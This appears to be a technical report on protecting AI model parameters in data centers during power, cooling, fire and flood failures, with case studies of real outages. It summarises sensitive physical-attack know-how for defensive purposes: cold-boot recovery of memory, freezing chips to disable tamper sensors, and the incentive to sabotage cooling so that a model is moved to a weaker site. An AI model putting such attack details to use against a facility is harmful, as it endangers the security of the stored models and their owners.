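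Custodians may also be hard to reach. If any three of five can approve a release, and each is independently available 90 percent of the time, at least three will be available 99.1 percent of the time. If all five had to approve, that would fall to 59 percent. Both figures could be too high for a real outage, because a storm that cuts the power may also close roads and bring down the phone network for all the custodians at once.

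Thiergart and colleagues extend their proposed two-person rule for keys to operations on the parameters, where at least one of the two people must be a custodian with the highest clearance in their scheme. Their draft leaves each organization to decide which commands the rule covers, including whether an ordinary restart needs two people. NIST, whose text the draft builds on, tells organizations to consider the risk of such rules when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. A stalled training run rarely endangers anyone, so safety is a weak reason to waive two-person approval for restarting one.

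One compromise is to let the cause of the restart determine the policy. If a single server fails while the hall has power and its alarms are working, the key service can release the key automatically. After an outage that affected the security equipment, the key service starts locked. Staff inspect the hall, then the custodians unlock the service once, and it can release keys to thousands of servers without further approval. The long delay occurs only after large failures, which are rare. An intruder who arrives before the inspection cannot get a key from the service by restarting a server.

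### Encryptors that block traffic when they fail

Recovery may also depend on links to other buildings. An inline network encryptor encrypts everything that passes through it on such a link. When it loses power or develops a fault, a fail-closed encryptor stops all traffic, while a fail-open one keeps the link running but could send data unencrypted. Keeping the data confidential requires the fail-closed kind, although each one adds a way for the link to go down.

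Thiergart and colleagues call for two encryptors in series on links between facilities, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. Using two makes interruptions more likely. If each device works 99.9 percent of the time and their faults are independent, the link is down for about 17.5 hours a year, twice as long as with one device. A second path with its own pair of encryptors would reduce that to about two minutes if the two paths also fail independently. They would not if all four devices shared a power feed, because one outage would stop them all.

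More devices also mean more keys to protect and more equipment to inspect. The draft lists redundancy for fail-closed encryptors under *Open questions*. Until an operator solves this, staff may be tempted to bypass a failed encryptor with a cable to restore a link, which would defeat the encryptor's purpose.

The order of startup matters too. An encryptor may need keys before it can carry traffic. If those keys come from a service in another building that can be reached only through the encryptor, the encryptor cannot get them. Operators can avoid this circular dependency by keeping a key module in each building, and they can find others by rehearsing a restart from a complete loss of power.

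### What stays in memory after the power goes

The main memory in servers is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the hardware normally refreshes each cell every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Most cells can hold their data for much longer, an effect called data remanence. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) cites a 2008 study by Halderman and colleagues in which a memory chip cooled to −50 °C kept 99.9 percent of its data for minutes without power.

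Estimates of how long memory chips keep data after losing power, without special cooling, range from "up to some seconds" in *Dataplant* (2019) to up to several minutes in *Simultaneous Many-Row Activation in Off-the-Shelf DRAM Chips* (2024). In a cold boot attack, an attacker recovers the data during this period by moving the chips to another machine or restarting the same machine with different software. The time available is similar to the alarm response times in ICD 705, so someone already in the room when the power fails might finish before the guards arrive.

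A key is a better target for an attacker than the parameters. If each bit has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving, a 256-bit key has a 77 percent chance of surviving intact. At that rate, about 1.6 percent of 16-bit parameters would contain at least one wrong bit, and some of those errors would change a parameter's value enormously. Even an attacker who recovered everything from one accelerator would have only that chip's share of the model, such as 28 GB out of 2 TB.

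Accelerator memory is harder to reach than ordinary memory modules because an attacker can't simply pull it out of the processor's package. *DeepFreeze* (2021) notes that the attacker would instead have to exploit a weakness in how the device starts up. Signature checks at startup therefore protect leftover data as well as keys. *DeepFreeze* recovered a machine-learning model from data left in memory, but on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer with far less memory than a data-center accelerator.

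*Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, describes cold boot attacks as a continuing concern in modern systems. *T-Edge* (2024) describes them as particularly effective against machines that are rarely switched off, such as servers. Neither work establishes how long an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory keeps its data without power. Charge leaks faster at higher temperatures, so memory still hot from training a model probably loses its data sooner than cold memory.

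### Defenses against recovery from memory

Memory encryption offers the strongest protection. In the design *T-Edge* describes, the circuit that controls the memory encrypts all data before it reaches the memory chips. If the processor creates a new random key at every start and keeps it only on the chip, the data left in memory becomes unreadable once that key is gone. Many systems instead scramble the data, mainly to improve the electrical signals, but *Dataplant* notes that researchers have already defeated this scrambling. *Dataplant* rates encryption as secure but too expensive for many low-cost devices. The expense matters less for a server that is already very expensive, though encryption can still slow access to memory.

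Another defense is to erase the memory. *Simultaneous Many-Row Activation in Off-the-Shelf DRAM Chips* shows that ordinary chips can overwrite up to 32 rows of cells at once, which makes erasure much faster, but erasing at shutdown still takes power. An accelerator with 192 GB of memory that can write 8 TB a second needs at least 24 milliseconds to overwrite all of it. In a hall without a UPS, the charge left in the server's power supply leaves little or no margin.

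*CODIC* (2021) instead proposes erasing the memory when power returns. This needs no stored energy and works however briefly the power was off. If the erasing circuit is inside the memory chip, moving the chip to another machine does not help the attacker. However, the data remains in the cells until someone switches the chip on or the charge leaks away.

Keys need protection even when the building has no power. Many HSMs have sensors with their own battery and erase the keys if someone opens the case. However, a module may also treat a flat battery as tampering and destroy keys that the owner still needs.

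Extreme cold can defeat tamper sensors as well as preserve data. In *Chypothermia*, Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) exposed programmable chips to liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. The sensors and clock circuits failed while the digital parts kept their data, so the chips did not erase their secrets. The team also tested an alarm circuit from OpenTitan, a security chip design, on a programmable chip and stopped it from erasing a key. A variant of the attack that combined milder cooling with a sudden voltage drop worked above −40 °C, in a range that a temperature sensor might have to accept as normal.

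Khojasteh Dana and colleagues did not test the HSMs that data centers use, and their attack requires specialist equipment and physical possession of the device. They also built a sensor that defends against the attack by heating itself to stay within its normal temperature range. The −40 °C limit exists for devices that must work in places like the Arctic. A data center's HSM sits in a heated building, so it could treat any temperature near freezing as a sign of tampering.

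### Emergency access

An outage brings in people who are not normally near the racks, such as electricians, generator mechanics and firefighters. Staff are also in a hurry to get the accelerators running again, and may load checkpoints while these outsiders are still in the building. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data center security standards for AI* warns that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment and recovery. It also finds that existing standards do not cover access to checkpoints well enough.

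The *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* requires an escort and constant observation for uncleared visitors, but its rules for firefighters and medics are looser. Emergency crews must be able to enter, and staff escort them "to the degree practical". If the crews see classified information, they sign a statement about it when feasible. The corresponding escort rule in the SL5 draft makes no exception for emergencies. A working facility would need one for people who save lives, but it could still require others, such as a mechanic repairing a generator, to wait for an escort.

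Safety and security rules can conflict in a fire. If the security alarm has failed, cleared staff are supposed to occupy the room, but a fire forces them to leave. The specification also allows guards around the outside instead, which still works during a fire. Guards at the exits can also record who comes out and what they are carrying.

Good records make an intrusion harder to overlook. The specification requires a visitor log, which staff can keep on paper, with each person's name, organization, citizenship, purpose, contact and time of visit. The alarm panel must keep at least six months of events in memory that survives a power loss, or print them as they happen. Staff must treat every alarm as an unauthorized entry until they have resolved it. The automatic reset must be off, and only cleared personnel may reset the system, and only after inspecting the room, so that nobody can dismiss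 an alarm as an electrical glitch without looking.

Security officers have to write these procedures before an emergency. Their plan must cover alarm failures and the admission of emergency crews, and the site must hold a drill at least once a year. Where attackers might overrun a facility, the plan must also include a way to destroy or remove secrets without electrical power. Destroying the keys to encrypted parameters is much faster than destroying the drives. It is also irreversible if no other copy of the keys exists.

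No widely reported case links the theft of model parameters to a power failure. This is only weak evidence that outages are safe, because an outage can also disable the cameras and logs that would reveal a theft, and a developer might not disclose a theft. The laboratory results show that some of the methods work on other hardware, but they don't show how often anyone tries them in a data center.

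## What a cooling failure does, and how fast

A liquid-cooled AI rack can reach its temperature limit within a minute of losing its cooling, and a chip can reach its limit within seconds if its coolant stops flowing. The hardware then cuts its own power to avoid damage. As in a power failure, the copies of the parameters in accelerator memory are lost, and a training run has to resume from its last checkpoint. Copies in storage usually survive, partly because storage equipment gives off much less heat.

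### How fast the coolant warms

When nothing carries heat out of a cooling loop, the heat from the chips warms the coolant at a rate that depends on how much coolant there is:

warming rate = power ÷ (coolant mass × specific heat)

Warming one kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4,186 joules (its specific heat). If cooling fails for a 130-kilowatt rack whose share of the loop is 100 kg of water, that water warms at 130,000 ÷ (100 × 4,186), or 0.31 °C per second. If the chips can tolerate water 15 °C warmer than usual, the water reaches that limit in about 48 seconds.

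Pipes and other metal also absorb some heat, which adds a little time. Cold plates catch only part of the heat, so the water warms more slowly. If they catch 80 percent, the water lasts 60 seconds, and the other 26 kilowatts go into the air of the hall. A denser 300-kilowatt rack with the same 100 kg of water has only 21 seconds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Fusion Intelligence for Digital Twinning AI Data Centers* that operators often keep their GPUs more than 85 percent busy to cover the cost, which leaves little slack when something fails.

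The 48-second figure applies when the rack's pumps keep running but the building's water loop takes no heat away, for example because the building's pumps have stopped. If only the chillers stop, the building's pumps still bring water from the whole loop to the coolant distribution unit (CDU). The loop may hold many tonnes of water, so the chips can have several minutes.

### Why lost flow at the chip acts faster

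*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) estimates the temperature of the hottest part of a chip with a simple relation:

chip temperature = coolant temperature + heat × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance is how many degrees hotter than the coolant a chip runs for each watt it gives off. It rises when the flow slows, because slower coolant carries heat away less well. If a chip gives off 1,000 watts, the coolant arrives at 40 °C and the resistance is 0.04 °C per watt, the chip runs at 80 °C. A failed chiller raises the coolant temperature gradually, and the chip warms by the same number of degrees. If a failing pump doubles the resistance, the same chip warms toward 120 °C, above the limit for most processors, although the coolant still arrives at 40 °C.

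If the coolant stops flowing completely, the chip's heat builds up in the cold plate and whatever touches it. One kilogram of copper under a 1,000-watt chip warms by about 2.6 °C per second, so a 15 °C margin lasts about six seconds. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* claims that a high-power chip can reach its temperature limit in under a second. Vertiv sells backup power for cooling equipment, and its figure probably describes a chip that was already near the limit.

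A whole server warms more slowly than one cold plate. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a server with eight GPUs, including its metal and the water inside it, absorbs 12,000 joules for each degree it warms. At 1,000 watts per GPU, the server warms by 0.67 °C per second without cooling. Based on the paper's figure for heat loss through the chassis, the server would have to be 640 °C hotter than its surroundings to shed all 8 kilowatts that way.

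An air-cooled storage rack gives off about 10 kilowatts of heat and contains a lot of metal. The last row of the table is based on an assumed 500 kg of metal with a heat capacity of 500 joules per kilogram per degree.

| Failure | What absorbs the heat | Power | Warming per second | Time to warm by 15 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building water stops, rack pumps run | 100 kg of water | 130 kW | 0.31 °C | 48 s |
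| Coolant stops in an eight-GPU server | The whole server | 8 kW | 0.67 °C | 22 s |
| Coolant stops at one chip | 1 kg of copper | 1 kW | 2.6 °C | 6 s |
| Air cooling stops at a storage rack | 500 kg of metal | 10 kW | 0.04 °C | 6 min |

In a real hall, the storage rack may have more than six minutes because the walls, floor and air also absorb heat, or less if AI racks next to it are heating the same air.

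### Throttling, halting and shutting down

As the temperature rises, a training cluster goes through three stages of protection.

1. Throttling. A chip near its limit lowers its clock speed to use less power. Training normally proceeds in step across all the accelerators, so one hot rack slows the whole job. If the rack's power falls by half, the 48 seconds become 96.
2. Job halt. Monitoring software or an operator stops the computation, and power falls toward its idle level. The parameters are still in memory, so this is the last good moment to save them.
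3. Forced shutdown. At a fixed maximum temperature the hardware cuts the power, without waiting for software to finish anything.

Whether there is time to save a last checkpoint depends on what failed. The 48 seconds after the building water stops are enough for a 15-second save, but a 60-second save fits only if the chips throttle or the job halts first. When coolant stops at the chip, even the 15-second save is too slow at full power. At a fifth of full power, the copper in the example takes almost 30 seconds to warm by 15 °C, which leaves enough time for the 15-second save. The software should therefore stop computing as soon as a flow sensor detects a problem, and then save, because waiting for a temperature alarm wastes most of the available time.

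Moving the job to another site takes far too long to protect the chips. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers a 5-kilowatt module weighing 25 kg, which warms by 0.4 °C per second and uses up a 25 °C margin in about a minute. It concludes that the hardware has to cut power within a few seconds at most, and that moving work elsewhere can only keep the service running. The paper is about computers in orbit, but the same calculation applies on the ground for the first minute.

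A forced shutdown during a save leaves a partial checkpoint, as a power cut does. The shutdown can also come too late for some parts. Vertiv warns that it protects the processor but that the surrounding memory and power regulators are a separate concern.

### What heat does to stored copies

Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso studied more than 100,000 hard disks at Google and reported in 2007 that warmer disks did not fail more often over most of the normal temperature range, except for a slight rise at the hot end. Almost none of those disks would have been in a hall at 50 °C, so the study is weak evidence about failures in a hall that hot.

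Memory errors show a similar pattern. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber found in 2009 that more than 8 percent of the memory modules in Google's servers had at least one error a year, but that temperature made little difference once they accounted for the machines' workload. Hot memory loses charge faster, so hardware typically refreshes the cells twice as often above 85 °C. The hardware can correct most errors in such servers. An uncorrectable error usually stops the machine, which is less harmful than a wrong parameter being saved in a checkpoint.

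Flash drives lose data when left hot and without power for a long time. The industry standard for enterprise drives, JEDEC's JESD218, requires a drive at the end of its rated write life to keep its data for three months without power at 40 °C. That time roughly halves with every 5 °C increase, so at 50 °C it is less than a month. A newer drive keeps its data much longer. An outage of a few hours is no threat to either, but worn drives left in a hot, abandoned building for a summer could lose their data.

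### What a leak does

A coolant leak can cause both an electrical failure and a loss of cooling. Coolant is usually water with additives, and it conducts electricity well enough to short-circuit a server board. The short circuit can destroy the board or trip a breaker that cuts power to the whole rack. The leak also lowers the pressure in the loop, so the other racks on it may lose their coolant flow. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* models six racks that share the pumps of one CDU. In that arrangement, a leak at one rack could overheat the other five.

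A leak does the most harm above equipment that holds the only copy of some data. Coolant that reaches a drive can ruin its electronics or corrode it over weeks. Encryption makes recovery harder, because a laboratory that salvages part of an encrypted drive still needs the key. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, reports that a leak and fire in part of a leased building disrupted Google's Spanner database service in 2023.

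Sensors under the pipes and at the connectors can detect a leak early, and valves can then isolate the leaking section. Closing a valve also stops the flow to every chip behind it, and a running chip overheats within a few seconds without coolant. The control system therefore has to cut power to those servers as it closes the valve, and there will rarely be time to save a checkpoint.

### Google's Dutch data center, July 2026

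Google Cloud (2026) published an unusually detailed report on a failure in its europe-west4-a zone in the Netherlands. The failure began when the grid voltage dropped for 3 milliseconds, far less time than the 2024 faults in Virginia lasted. The breakers on both utility feeds tripped. One of the two rotary UPS systems took over its load, but the other failed, and one row of racks lost power completely.

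The voltage drop also knocked out a chiller controller that should have signaled the water pumps to restart. Without that signal no water flowed, and the chillers shut themselves down even though they still had power. Construction work had put a second cooling system out of service. Staff eventually restored circulation by switching the pumps from automatic to manual control.

This hall was at least partly air-cooled, so it warmed over hours instead of seconds. The times below are in minutes after the voltage drop.

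| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 41 | Network switches report more than 60 °C |
| 68 | All six clusters of one storage service shut down automatically |
| 125 | The hall reaches 44 °C, above the safe operating limit |
| 156 | Staff begin shutting down the servers of another service |
| 281 | Cooling is fully back |

The storage clusters stopped almost an hour and a half before staff began shutting down those servers. The order may have done no harm here, because these were separate services. For a training run it would be the wrong order, because the accelerators would still hold the newest parameters and there would be nowhere to save them.

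Customers were without some services for 14 hours and 55 minutes, more than three times as long as the cooling was out. A technician had to go to the site to restore the machines that staff use for remote access, and engineers then restarted and checked equipment in stages. Google Cloud reported that all the storage clusters came back healthy and mentioned no lost data. Its remedies include a portable UPS for the chiller controllers, earlier temperature alerts and faster automatic shutdown.

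### Amazon's Northern Virginia data center, May 2026

On May 7, 2026, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in Northern Virginia overheated. Several chillers in one hall had failed at the same moment, according to *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026) by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that ran on servers in the building. AWS said in status updates, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), that servers shut down automatically when they exceeded their operating temperature. AWS needed 21 and a half hours to restore cooling to its earlier capacity, and it restarted racks only as fast as the cooling allowed.

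It is unclear why the redundancy failed. AWS did not say in its updates how many spare chillers it had or why several stopped together, and The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia, knocking Coinbase offline* noted at the time that the company had not explained the failure. Simultaneous failure suggests a shared cause, such as a common controller, power feed or water supply.

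The redundancy worked at a larger scale. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers that are supposed to fail independently, and the other zones in Virginia kept running. Coinbase could not benefit because it had placed all five servers of its trading system close together to reduce delays. The system needs a majority of its servers to operate, so it stopped when three went down. InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading* (2026) reports that the system could not move to another zone automatically, so engineers had to change the code during the outage and rebuild the cluster by hand. AI developers also pack accelerators together to reduce delays, and a training job that can restart only on its original hardware has to wait for that hardware to cool.

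Most of the data was temporarily unavailable but not lost. A small number of storage volumes were still impaired when AWS closed the incident after almost 28 hours, and AWS did not say in its updates whether the owners recovered all their data. During the outage, AWS advised customers who needed to recover quickly to restore from snapshots in an unaffected zone. A developer with recent checkpoints in another zone could have done the same. ScyllaDB (2026), which runs databases for customers on AWS, was replacing a few affected machines that evening and had seen no data loss.

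### CyrusOne's Illinois data center, November 2025

CyrusOne's data center in Aurora, Illinois, houses the trading systems of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. A cooling failure there stopped trading for more than ten hours on November 28, though the site never lost power. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that, according to CyrusOne's statement to Bloomberg, staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system became overloaded, and CME said that the first attempts to fix it made things worse and led several chillers to fail.

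The site appears to have had ample backup cooling. *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market* (de Wet, 2025) describes the system as N+2, meaning it had two more units than it needed. Spare units protect against separate breakdowns, but an error in preparing the towers for winter can affect the whole plant at once. The roughly 20-year-old site did not automate critical functions, according to Carrier Management (2025). Industry executives told the outlet that the outage shows what can happen without automatic controls to override human mistakes. CyrusOne has since installed more backup cooling and changed its cold-weather procedures.

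Neither company reported any lost data. CME had a backup site near New York, but it decided against the complicated move because the information it had suggested a short outage. Training companies could easily make the same misjudgment, since each extra hour of waiting seems less disruptive than relocating, even if the whole delay turns out to be more disruptive.

### Keeping the coolant moving

Pumps need little power compared with the chips they cool. A 130-kilowatt rack needs about 3.1 kg of water per second if the water warms by 10 °C. Pumping that water at a pressure of 2 bar, with pumps that are 50 percent efficient, takes about 1.2 kilowatts, or 1 percent of the rack's load. It is therefore practical to put the pumps on a UPS even where the accelerators have none.

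A UPS for the accelerators but not the pumps is the combination to avoid, because in a grid failure the chips keep producing heat after the coolant stops. In a hall like Microsoft's near Atlanta, where the GPUs have no backup power, a grid failure stops the chips and the pumps together, leaving only the heat already in the metal.

Google's failure shows that the controllers need backup power as much as the pumps do. But they should not all depend on the same UPS. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) reported that a blown component in one UPS led all its chillers and water pumps to shut down. The data center overheated, and staff began switching off computers to reduce the heat. When the laboratory wrote its report, it did not yet know why every chiller and pump had stopped.

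Stored cold water can keep a hall cool while its chillers restart. Cooling a 4-megawatt hall for ten minutes takes about 57 tonnes of water, or 57 cubic meters, if the water warms by 10 °C. Honeywell Aerospace's *Thermal Response Module* is a commercial product for the same purpose. In the Dutch outage, a tank would have helped only if something had restarted the pumps.

Spare CDUs protect the loop inside the hall. A design published by Datacenter Forum serves 32 racks of 130 kilowatts each with six CDUs and two spares, each able to remove 750 kilowatts. The cold plates could pass up to 3,800 kilowatts to the liquid. With two CDUs out of service, the other six can remove 4,500 kilowatts. After a third failure, the remaining five would fall 50 kilowatts short, which slight throttling would cover. But if one electrical fault stopped four of the eight, the shortfall would be 800 kilowatts, about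 a fifth of the heat. Data Center Dynamics' *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* quotes advice to keep redundant loops, pumps and heat exchangers fully independent and to switch between them automatically. The Datacenter Forum design also has two sets of pipes in each rack, dripless connectors, leak sensors and valves that close automatically.

### Shutting down in the right order

If the cooling cannot be saved, the order in which machines stop decides how much work survives. A sensible sequence would be:

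1. stop the computation, which removes most of the heat;
2. write a checkpoint and confirm that it is complete;
3. switch off the accelerators;
4. copy the checkpoint to another building, if the network is still up;
5. switch off the storage;
6. keep the key service, alarms and cameras running for as long as possible.

Switching off the accelerators early gives the storage much more time before it overheats. In a hall with 32 AI racks of 130 kilowatts each and ten storage racks of 10 kilowatts each, the AI racks produce about 98 percent of the heat. Storage with its own cooling system would have even more time.

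Software has to start this sequence, because people can't react quickly enough to protect a liquid-cooled rack. It can use the rate of warming as well as the temperature. If a loop warms by 0.3 °C per second, five seconds of readings are enough to show that it has lost its cooling, long before the water is dangerously hot. Each false alarm interrupts the whole job, but the operator can limit the interruption to perhaps a minute by having the software first pause the job and save a checkpoint, then cut power only if the temperature keeps rising.

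### Moving a model to a less protected site

When repairs will take days, a developer may want to move its work to another data center. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can transfer a 2-terabyte model in under three minutes and a 14-terabyte checkpoint in about 19, so copying the data is rarely the obstacle. Finding thousands of free accelerators is harder, and the available ones may be in a facility with weaker security.

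Moving an encrypted copy exposes little, and the developer can do it long before any emergency. The risk begins when the new site receives the key, because the parameters are then unencrypted inside accelerators that the developer may not own, in a building where other people control entry. The approved list for attestation may not include those machines, in which case someone has to add them in a hurry or switch off the check. After the emergency, copies may remain on drives, in caches and in the host's backups. Destroying the temporary key makes the encrypted copies useless but doesn't affect any unencrypted ones.

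If a cooling emergency would move a model to a less secure site, anyone who wants its parameters has a reason to cause one, for example by tampering with the cooling controls. A developer can remove that incentive by deciding in advance where the model may run. Before any emergency, the developer reviews the alternative site's security, installs approved hardware and appoints key custodians there. The key service releases keys only to approved locations. If no site with equal protection is available, the developer keeps the model off.

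That policy is expensive. Stopping 100,000 accelerators for a day loses 2.4 million accelerator-hours, and if the model serves customers, its owner may lose their business as well. For a training run, the case for waiting is strong, because the run can resume from its checkpoint when the cooling returns. For a model in public use, the developer could compromise by keeping a smaller or older model, whose theft would do less harm, ready at the less protected site.

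## Fire, flooding and attack, and where backup copies are kept

Power and cooling failures usually leave the stored copies of a model intact, but a fire, flood or attack can destroy the drives that hold them. The Energy Incident Register, an independent public database, gives a rough idea of where such incidents start. It listed 93 fires, power failures and similar incidents at data centers in 26 countries since 2010, according to an October 2026 ServerNews report citing Data Center Dynamics. UPS and battery rooms accounted for 22 and backup generators for 15. Fire or heat played a part in 52, of which the register classed 18 as major.

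Backup power equipment is the most common known origin of these incidents. But the register relies on public reports, and 53 of its entries list no component. Reporters notice a burning battery room more easily than a failed breaker, so battery rooms may be overrepresented in the 40 entries that list one.

The trend is also uncertain. An earlier version of the register listed only 8 incidents from 2024, 20 from 2025 and 19 from 2026 up to that point. The register now lists 174 incidents, of which only 50 date from 2024 or later, so nearly all the additions are older cases. Donnellan and colleagues, who consider public reports a poor source on outages, also find that major fires have gradually become more frequent. They see lithium-ion UPS batteries as a clear contributing factor, but say that the rapid construction of new data centers may explain part of the increase.

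### The fire in Daejeon

On the evening of September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service, a South Korean government data center in Daejeon. Contractors were moving aging batteries from the server floor to the basement as a precaution. Accounts differ on where the fire began. Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025) traces it to a pack in the basement, while The Asia Business Daily's *384 Battery Packs Destroyed in NIRS Fire... Government Work Networks 'Paralyzed' (Comprehensive)* (2025) shows the burned window of a fifth-floor computer room and attributes the damage to an exploding battery. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours and destroyed all 384 battery packs at the site.

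The fire halted 647 government services, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. By Monday afternoon, almost three days later, staff had restored 73 of them. Police investigated four people involved in the battery work on suspicion of negligence.

Most of the data survived. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 systems the fire took down had backups. The exception, the G-Drive, held officials' work documents and lost 858 TB. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that the loss affected about 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies, and that external backup was not possible because the G-Drive used large, slow storage.

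That explanation is only partly convincing. Reading 858 TB at one gigabyte per second takes about ten days, which is slow but feasible. After the first full copy, a backup system only has to transfer what has changed. Cost or priorities may have mattered more than the speed of the drives.

An AI developer can easily accumulate as much data, since 858 TB is only about 61 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model in training. The developer only needs to copy to another site the finished model, which takes up 2 TB, and one 14 TB checkpoint every few hours, which limits the lost work to those few hours.

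### The fire in Strasbourg

On March 10, 2021, a fire destroyed SBG2, a data center in Strasbourg owned by the French hosting company OVHcloud, and damaged several rooms in SBG1, a neighboring building. Uptime Institute's *Learning from the OVHcloud data center fire* reports early signs that a UPS had failed and that technicians had worked extensively on at least one UPS earlier that day.

The layout may have helped the fire spread. Operators often put battery cabinets next to the UPS units, so a burning UPS can heat the batteries until they ignite, though Uptime did not know whether OVHcloud had arranged them this way. SBG2 was also a tower in which warm air rose through the center and drew in cool air from outside. Uptime's analysis mentions concerns that this design saves energy in normal operation but acts like a chimney in a fire.

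Some customers permanently lost their data because their backups were in the same complex as the originals. In 2023, a commercial court in Lille ordered OVHcloud to compensate a customer who had paid for backups that were all kept in the same building as the original. A developer who rents storage can unknowingly face the same risk, because "backup" in a contract may mean only a second set of drives. The contract should name the building where backups are kept, or at least guarantee a minimum distance between them and the original.

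The Daejeon fire followed work on the backup power equipment, and the Strasbourg fire apparently did too. Battery and UPS maintenance is planned in advance, so a developer can make sure a recent checkpoint has reached another site before the technicians start.

### How a battery fire spreads

Lithium-ion batteries are compact and last a long time, but one faulty cell can set fire to a whole room through a process called thermal runaway. Ellis (2026) describes this process in *The Biggest Threat To Today’s Data Centers Is In The Battery Room*.

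1. Overcharging, damage or a manufacturing defect makes one cell heat up.
2. The heat melts the separator, a thin film that keeps the two electrodes apart. They short-circuit, which produces much more heat.
3. The materials in the cell break down and release both fuel and oxygen. The temperature can pass 538 °C within seconds.
4. The sealed cell bursts and heats its neighbors, which go through the same steps.

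Burning battery cells produce their own oxygen, so keeping air away does not reliably stop the fire. Firefighters have to cool the batteries, usually with a lot of water. In 2024, batteries exploded and burned on the third floor of a Digital Realty data center in Singapore. Firefighters used four water jets, the sprinklers and a robot, according to *Failure Event*, an entry in the database of EPRI, an American electric power research institute. The building had only minor structural damage, but the disruption to servers was significant.

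Older lead-acid batteries regularly emit hydrogen, so their rooms need ventilation to keep it from building up. Healthy lithium-ion cells do not, so hydrogen near them is probably an early warning that a cell is failing. Ellis says that NFPA 855, an American fire standard for energy storage, requires continuous gas detection as well as exhaust fans. An operator can connect the gas detector to software that disconnects the suspect batteries and starts copying the newest checkpoint off site.

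The choice of battery also affects safety. The packs in Daejeon used nickel, manganese and cobalt, a chemistry that stores a lot of energy in little space. Uptime Institute reports that more operators now prefer lithium iron phosphate or lithium titanate batteries, which take up more room but are safer and last longer.

Ampace (2026), which makes UPS batteries, tested how far a fire would spread by heating one module in a densely packed row of fully charged cabinets until it burned. The fire went out by itself after about 40 minutes without spreading to another module or setting off the sprinklers. However, the company was reporting on its own product, from a single test with one faulty module. The test provides little evidence of how aging packs would behave while workers disconnect them and carry them to another floor.

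Batteries inside the racks may be safe enough for accelerators, which hold only temporary copies of the parameters. But they are a poor choice for storage, because no wall can separate a battery from a drive in the same cabinet.

### What walls and distance achieve

A fire-rated wall mainly delays a fire's spread. A two-hour rating means the design held back a standard test fire for two hours. The October 2022 fire at a data center in Pangyo, near Seoul, began in a battery room and spread quickly to the rest of the building. Uptime Institute's *Major data center fire highlights criticality of IT services* says it took about eight hours to bring under control. The Daejeon fire lasted almost three times as long.

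In two hours, a 100-gigabit-per-second link can transfer 90 TB, enough for six 14 TB checkpoints. This works only if the storage and network still have power, and firefighters often want the electricity off before they spray water. Copying should therefore start at the first gas or smoke alarm, with the newest complete checkpoint going first.

Putting the batteries in a separate building protects the parameters better than a wall does. Firefighters can use as much water as they need, or let the batteries burn out, without harming the drives. The servers will probably lose their backup power, but a training run would lose at most some recent work. A separate building requires longer cables and more land. Generators and their fuel tanks belong outside the storage building for the same reason as the batteries.

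No floor of a shared building is ideal for batteries. If they are on an upper floor, the water used to fight a fire runs down into the rooms below. If they are in a basement, smoke and heat rise into the rooms above, and a flood can reach the batteries. The plan in Daejeon to move batteries off the server floor was sensible, but the move itself was dangerous.

These measures reduce the chance of losing a site, but they can't replace a backup copy at another site. Uptime Institute reports that a battery-room fire at an STT Global Data Centres site in New Delhi in June 2026 caused extensive damage and possibly data loss.

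### Water, gas and drainage

Sprinklers that deliver 12 liters a minute per square meter over an area of 230 square meters release about 2.8 tonnes of water a minute, or 166 tonnes an hour. In a closed hall of 1,000 square meters with no drains, the water would be 17 centimeters deep after an hour, enough to reach the lowest drives in many racks. Floor drains, sloping floors and raised racks prevent this. In a highly secure facility, the drains and sprinkler pipes are also openings in the wall. Thiergart and colleagues require in their draft that such openings, including those for fire suppression, leave the secure perimeter intact.

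Donnellan and colleagues say that very early smoke detection combined with sprinklers is widely recognized as the most effective protection against battery fires, but that it may cause more precautionary outages than other systems. In Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, the share of impactful outages blamed on fire suppression rose by six percentage points, a change within the survey's margin of error. A pre-action system lowers the risk of accidental soaking because its pipes stay dry until a detector finds smoke, and each sprinkler then opens only if it gets hot.

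Many computer rooms use gas instead, which puts out ordinary fires without wetting anything. But gas rushing out of a nozzle can be loud enough to damage hard disks, whose heads move a few billionths of a meter above a spinning platter. During a test at the bank ING's data center in Bucharest in 2016, the noise damaged dozens of disks and interrupted the bank's services for about ten hours. Keeping a second copy on another disk in the same room doesn't protect against this, since both disks are exposed to the same noise.

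Flash drives have no moving parts, so the noise does not affect them. Developers tend to keep active checkpoints on flash and older copies on hard disks, so the copies meant for emergencies may be more vulnerable than the active ones. Quieter nozzles aimed away from the racks and a second copy on flash or tape both reduce the risk.

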